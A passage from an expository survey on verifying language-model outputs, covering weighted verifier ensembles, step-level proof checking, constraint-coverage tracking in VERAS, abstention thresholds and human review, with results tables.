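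Iyengar's results with Weaver's published scores are less encouraging. On MATH-500, picking the answer with the highest score gave 86% to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA it gave only about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call, so a system that works on one set of questions still needs testing on others. Iyengar used a larger set of GPQA questions and an older version of Llama, which may explain part of the gap between 43% and 72.1%.

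Weaver assumes that verifiers err independently, given whether an answer is correct. This is a weakness because verifiers that make the same mistakes often agree, which can lead Weaver to overestimate their accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional verifier helped less than the last, which they attribute partly to shared biases on hard questions. Weaver also struggled on the AIMO 2024 competition problems, where few of the candidate answers were right. Weighting reduces the false positives and false negatives that are specific to individual verifiers, but it does not correct for wrong answers that most verifiers accept.

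### Checking a proof step by step

If every verifier accepts a false theorem, it will pass however many votes are added. Sun's strict step-level verifier, described earlier, therefore makes the model write out every step and support every outside theorem. It initially marks each step "open" and records what the step uses from the proof and from outside it.

A step becomes "verified" only if it meets both requirements. For a step to become "flawed", the model must point to a specific false statement or invalid inference, and a second review must confirm the flaw. After five rounds in a row without progress, the system rejects the proof with some steps still open.

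Sun compared this with simpler uses of GPT-5.4 and of Codex, the coding agent that also ran the strict method. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Right verdicts (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 reads the whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16 |
| Codex reads the whole proof | 7.3 | 8 | 15.3 |
| Codex checks one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
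| Strict step-level checking | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Strict checking was no more accurate overall than checking one sentence at a time. It caught one more invalid proof but failed to verify one more valid one. That tradeoff is worthwhile if accepted proofs will go into the literature, but less so if each rejection makes a mathematician recheck correct work. By the calculation at the start of this section, rejecting ten out of ten invalid proofs is still consistent with a false acceptance rate of 26%.

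Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 verdicts right when Sun simply asked it to find flaws or gaps. Sun suspects that the model's training data included public discussion of these problems. The strict system's logs were easier to audit for such exposure, and Sun discarded and repeated any run that mentioned the source of the problems.

In one case, the verifier wrongly rejected a proof for problem 10 because the proof divides by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The stated condition allows those entries to be zero, but experts assume they are positive. In another case, the verifier accepted a valid proof after Sun supplied the problem's original conditions and a reference solution. Sun proposes that the system ask an expert about such ambiguities. Answering such a question takes far less time than reviewing the whole proof.

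### Tracking how much has been verified

A loop that reports only "pass" or "fail" can't distinguish a flawed step from an "open" one, which nobody has yet shown to be right or wrong. *VERAS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps this distinction for planning and scheduling problems, where a language-model agent writes a program that produces a plan.

One task is to schedule 36 operations. Several rooms share a single robotic scope, so no two operations can use it at once. An agent overlooked this rule when writing both the scheduling program and the checks. The schedule passed those checks but failed the outside evaluation.

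In VERAS, programs check the finished plan against the task's rules and record which families of constraints they covered. The next action depends on that record:

- If a check finds a violation, the agent repairs the plan.
- If the checks find no violation but leave some requirements uncovered, a separate model with a fresh context reads the task and the plan and looks for a counterexample.
- If time remains, the agent tries to improve the plan, for instance by lowering its cost.

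After each revision, the system restores the previous version if the new one breaks the required format or worsens any violation it can check. This protects against damage from revision, but only to properties that the checks cover.

With GPT-5.4, VERAS passed 46 of 107 benchmark tasks (42.99%), compared with a published 38 (35.51%) for Codex with the same model. VERAS passed 12 of the 34 hard tasks and Codex passed 7, while both passed 16 of the 41 medium ones. Ma and colleagues used results from this benchmark while developing the system, and they didn't rerun Codex or match its computing budget, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller. In a separate test on six hard tasks, VERAS passed five with its separate reviewing model and none without it, but six tasks and single runs are too few to measure the reviewer's contribution precisely.

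The reviewing model is meant to catch false acceptances caused by missing checks. It may still misread a requirement the same way as the agent, because a fresh context doesn't give it different training. Even then, the record of what was checked is useful. For one plan involving electric aircraft, it shows that the checks examined 33 timelines and found no violations involving release times, turnaround times, overlaps or locations. This is a narrower claim than "the plan is valid", and someone who knows the task can see what it omits.

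### When no verifier is good enough

The system can also decline to answer. Under Stroebl and colleagues' scoring, in which a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L, returning an answer that is right with probability q pays only if:

q > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 4 points, q must exceed 80%. On those tasks, the lenient verifier in the earlier example would not justify answering, because its accepted answers were right at most 69% of the time. The strict one, at 86%, would. Abstention limits the harm from false acceptances but leaves more tasks undone. It works only if the estimate of q is sound, which again requires labels.

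Human review can recover some of the unanswered cases. VERGE, for example, referred a label to a person if it kept flipping. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) had one model propose results in economic theory and another try to refute them. Koren then decided which objections were sound. The critic raised many false alarms, such as treating a standard convention as an error. Koren's rule is to check the specific algebra before accepting or dismissing an objection. Sound objections tended to come with a counterexample or identify a step that didn't follow. In the paper's single worked example, this process overturned three claims that Koren had initially believed.

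Reviewing only the cases where verifiers disagree misses errors that all of them make, so a reviewer should also check a random sample of accepted outputs. The reviewer's verdicts on that sample give a direct estimate of how many accepted outputs are wrong, and provide labels for the next time the verifier is measured.

Koren also had a team of agents flag every unproved step. A reviewing agent could then approve a result, approve it with flags, or reject it. The flags made the team's paper look less finished than one written by a single model in one pass, but the single model's paper had received the least checking. Koren warns that the mathematics in all the examples remains unverified, so the comparison covers only how openly each method reported its gaps.

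A report on any output can list its constraints in the same way. Suppose the user who wanted the water shutoff notice had also asked for a polite tone. With an invented error rate for the judge, the report might read:

| Constraint | Checked by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 words | Program that splits the text at spaces | Passed (94 words) |
| Exactly four bullet points | Program | Passed |
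| Polite tone | LLM judge that accepted 12 of 100 impolite notices in a trial | Passed |
| Correct date | Nothing | Not checked |

The last row tells the user to confirm the date before sending the notice.
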